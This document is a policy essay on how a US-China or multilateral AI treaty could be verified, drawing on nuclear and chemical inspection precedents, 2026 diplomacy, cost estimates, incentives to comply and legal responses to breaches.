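In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

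Some invented figures show what a few extra visits are worth. Suppose that 100 doubtful tremors occur in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors visit three at random, the chance that they find at least one test is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 27 per cent.

Seven visits would have a 53 per cent chance of finding a test. Better instruments would help more than extra visits. If the instruments identified 80 of the 90 earthquakes in advance, three visits would have an 89 per cent chance of finding a test. Under an AI treaty, AI could likewise rule out most of the innocent buildings, so that a government would have to admit fewer foreign inspectors.

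Daley warns that better analysis also lets the verifier infer more about things the agreement does not cover, such as how far ahead a company is. Hiding those things leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand more inspections. An article in Lawfare gives a more hopeful view of cryptographic checks that keep the underlying data secret. These checks suit records inside a declared data centre, but they cannot limit what inspectors see when they walk through a suspicious building.

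Both numbers in 1963 were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. An AI treaty would need the same judgment. Negotiators can use the 3/n rule to calculate how much certainty 300 random checks will give them, but they would still have to decide whether that is enough.

### Who does the inspecting

When two rival states sign a treaty, they usually inspect each other. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and on inspectors from an institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time.

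Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the difference. Among n states there are

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs that might inspect each other. Two states make one pair, ten make 45, and 190 make about 18,000.

The 99 mechanisms are not all independent choices, since each treaty contributes three on average, and the percentages show what states chose rather than what worked best. Still, they suggest that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would use American and Chinese inspectors, as both MIRI's draft and Plan A do. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a close precedent. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Inspectors could count chips leaving a packaging plant in a similar way. But the leading packaging plants are in Taiwan, and an agreement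 that also bound Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would probably need an institution.

All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of monitoring are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven that forbid concealment. Such clauses would also help with AI, because disguise defeats a satellite search for data centres. If a treaty banned concealment, hiding a cooling plant would itself be a breach, and nobody would have to prove what the chips were computing. The parties would need to define concealment carefully, because some of Amazon's ordinary data centres have no obvious fans outside.

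Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a multilateral treaty. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send people to investigate anomalies. A sufficiently unusual reading would trigger a visit automatically, because states have been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections partly automatic. A member has to request a challenge inspection, but it then proceeds unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

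Automatic visits would produce many false accusations. In the earlier example, the detector flagged about 300 lawful sites. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so an inspectorate of similar size could handle 300 visits, but governments might find so many visits to lawful sites harder to accept.

Staffing is another difficulty. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Two hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, less than the price of the chips in the secret hall. States can afford that, but they would find it harder to keep inspectors independent if those inspectors expect to work next for the companies they inspect.

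China already admits international inspectors to some nuclear plants. *Local detours on a narrow path* regards this as a useful precedent for AI, although it warns that Chinese regulators may lack the independence or power to uphold even national law. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. That weakens the precedent, because an AI treaty would have to cover sites that China would prefer not to show.

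### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials are discussing AI, but not limits on it. The talks go back to a May 2026 summit in Beijing. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no similar statement.

Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides also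 expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A communication channel between states can come shortly before a more substantive agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. But a hotline requires neither side to give anything up, so agreeing to one is poor evidence that either would accept inspections.

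The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced mixed signals. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

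The pledge on military decisions would be very hard to verify. A satellite cannot show whether an officer took part in a decision, let alone whether the officer had time to think. Detailed rules on mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons would face severe political obstacles, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School.

The US government also objects to world institutions in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. That position would rule out the inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want, but would still allow two countries to inspect each other. A switch that China could operate, however, goes far beyond anything the US and Chinese governments have announced.

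The United Nations is moving slowly on a related subject, autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start writing rules for them. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. If training efficiency triples each year, a compute limit that took two years to draft would permit nine times as much capability by the time it was ready.

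American companies have promised more than their government has. In September, six of them signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. Its most useful element is independent auditing, because an auditor who learns to check a company's compute records could later do the same work under a treaty.

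Acceptance depends largely on whom the auditors answer to. Congressman Ro Khanna wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also says that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight. Public opinion might increase pressure for external oversight. In a September poll, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage.

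### What American, Chinese and European experts recommend

Researchers from the rival countries can agree on more than their governments do. On 24 November, twelve American, Chinese and European authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They look for cooperation on risks that cross borders, and suggest that the two countries turn shared safety goals into specific claims that the other side can check. They discuss three complementary ways of checking, based respectively on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also want research on verification tools that both countries can trust.

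Shih and colleagues do not consider a full system ready. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both governments would accept will take further research, testing and talks with officials and companies. More capable AI may call for more ambitious measures, which they think should be prepared for. Their proposal is a long way from Plan A, but the two governments could later adopt Plan A without undoing any of it.

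### What Plan A would cost

The cost of verification is not the main obstacle. Plan A estimates that the first verification hardware will cost less than $10 billion, and that equipment in new data centres will add 0.1 to 1 per cent to their price. The chips alone for a site with 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, so the equipment would add at least $3 million to $31 million. Companies would lose far more from the slowdown itself.

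Plan A would leave governments little time. Friedman calculates in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI compute in about three years. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to enter into force after the first states signed it. Even if engineers finished the monitoring equipment within the one or two years that Plan A allows, governments would still have to pass laws, train inspectors and win over the countries that make the chips, which would want something in return, such as security guarantees or access to technology.

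The plan's proposers do not expect governments to adopt it. Friedman notes that they individually put the chance of adoption at 3 to 15 per cent, and that their analysis puts the risk of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 per cent. Together, these figures imply about a 2 to 8 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and it stays sound for a decade.

### Why a state would stay in

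Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can detect violations without giving states a reason to comply. The terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are those Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal preserved America's lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Even if Chinese leaders fully understood the risks of AI, they might still prefer a weaker system that they control.

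The best answer is that monitoring changes what a state gains by cheating. Suppose that staying in the deal is worth B a month more to a state than an open race, and that the deal has T months left to run. Secret cheating earns the state an extra G a month until the others notice after D months and the deal ends. The state does better to comply when

G × D < B × (T − D).

If a state gains ten times as much per month from cheating as from the deal, and the deal has five years left, complying is better for it only if the other parties would notice the cheating within about five and a half months. Faster detection can therefore keep a state in the agreement even if its leaders' goals stay the same.

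Monitoring can also make a deal worth more to a government by letting it see that its rival is complying. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause. Better verification would address that worry by showing whether China had paused.

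The formula also shows where Friedman is right. If B is zero or negative, so that a state prefers the race, no detector is fast enough. If leaders expect the deal to collapse soon, T shrinks and cheating becomes more attractive, so widespread belief in a 48 per cent risk of failure would make failure more likely.

Whether states would accept AI monitoring depends heavily on whether their leaders believe they can win the AI race. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure of keeping a lead. A country that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to give rivals warning of its progress. Bessent has said that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the US government does not yet seem willing to trade it away.

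Domestic politics can also end a deal. Friedman points out that American AI companies and data centres are private, that courts would hear their claims, and that formal treaties need the Senate's consent. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement, but the next president can leave it just as easily. President Obama made the Iran nuclear deal that way in 2015, and President Trump left it less than three years later.

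### Responses to a breach

If inspectors find the secret hall and the state refuses to close it, the other states' legal options depend partly on whether that state joined the agreement. The table gives the general position under the UN Charter, the law of treaties and the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

| Response | Against a member in breach | Against a non-member |
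|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell chips or services | Lawful unless a trade agreement forbids it | The same |
| Suspend one's own duties under the treaty | Lawful after a serious breach | Does not apply |
| Countermeasures, such as breaking another promise to the violator | Lawful if proportionate, without force, and meant to restore compliance | Unavailable, because the state broke no promise |
| Seize a cargo of chips at sea | Usually needs consent from the country where the ship is registered | The same |
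| Use force | Self-defence or Security Council approval; advance consent is disputed | Self-defence or Security Council approval |

The most explicit proposal to use force is Article XII of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The article lets a member take "Protective Actions" when credible evidence shows that anyone, member or not, is building superintelligence or is about to. These can include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

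The article also requires the acting state to protect civilians where practical and forbids it from using the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The treaty's executive council reviews each action, and other members promise not to retaliate against one that meets the rules. But the state does not need the council's approval in advance, so it initially decides for itself whether its evidence justifies firing missiles.

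Article XII appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend it to an imminent attack, often using a test from an American-British dispute over an 1837 raid on a steamboat, the *Caroline*. Under this test, the danger must be so immediate that it leaves no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Far fewer lawyers accept strikes on a threat that may arise later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, arguing that it would produce nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

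A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could hardly pass this test, since anyone can download models trained with several times as much compute. A project close to superintelligence would be a stronger case, but experts would disagree about how close it was and whether the result would amount to an attack. Treaty members cannot settle the matter among themselves, because the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it.

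Force also works badly against the states most likely to have enough chips. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, so Article XII mainly threatens weaker countries. Even a successful strike may miss a copy of the model saved elsewhere, and the attacked state may stop cooperating with inspectors. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and the agency's inspectors left the country.

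Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal forum Just Security, that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Article XII applies when such constraints have failed. The two could be parts of one system, and a state that had to act under Article XII would have a much better case if it could cite several years of audits. But audits require access, which a non-member has not granted.

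### States that never join

A state that has not joined an agreement can refuse its inspectors, and other states have no general right to stop that state's trade. In December 2002 the Spanish navy intercepted a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the cargo go because no law forbade the sale. A shipment of chips between two countries outside an AI treaty would raise the same problem.

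Suppliers of AI chips have more influence than navies over whether states join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required its members to restrict trade in the harmful chemicals with non-members. Staying outside became costly, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. AI chips suit similar trade restrictions because so few companies make them. But the Protocol's members could also offer substitutes for the chemicals, and a country that gave up its own AI development would want a substitute too, perhaps guaranteed access to approved models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain, help with civilian nuclear power, but India and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons.

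### Where a few states or firms could start

Advance notice of large training runs is less demanding for governments than a limit on them. Daley considers an American-Chinese agreement under which each side declares every run above a set size and lets the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI without being surprised by the other's large runs. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice. Notice works best for runs of about 10²⁷ FLOP, which need too many chips to hide easily. For runs as small as 10²⁴ FLOP, each side would mostly have to trust the other to declare them.

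The two countries could also test inspections on a small scale. Friedman doubts Plan A but supports managed access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for catastrophic abilities, and some relief from export controls in return for cooperation. Each country could open to inspection one group of chips that serves customers and does no military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines simple monitoring hardware in data centres with one jointly verified centre for confidential checks. Such a trial would show whether a rival could fool the engineers' prototypes, and either government could end it without losing much.

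Supplier countries do not need China's agreement to keep a common register of new chips. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could begin with records their companies already hold. China would probably treat the register as another export control, and might build its own supply faster in response. The register would be more useful to a later treaty if the supplier countries offered to let Chinese inspectors see it in exchange for equivalent records from Huawei and SMIC.

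Companies can start even sooner. The six signatories of the White House accord could regularly disclose how they use compute, have their outside auditors check the disclosures, and publish the results. Rivals would then have some evidence that a company had slowed down as promised. But without a legal penalty, a company could stop publishing as soon as the figures became embarrassing.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building a deliberately incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they want to. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now favours a similar sequence, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to do the same. An American licensing requirement for large training runs would be an execution gate that no foreign government could switch off. Chinese inspectors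 could later ask to see the licensing records, which would be a much smaller request than asking for shared control of the gate.
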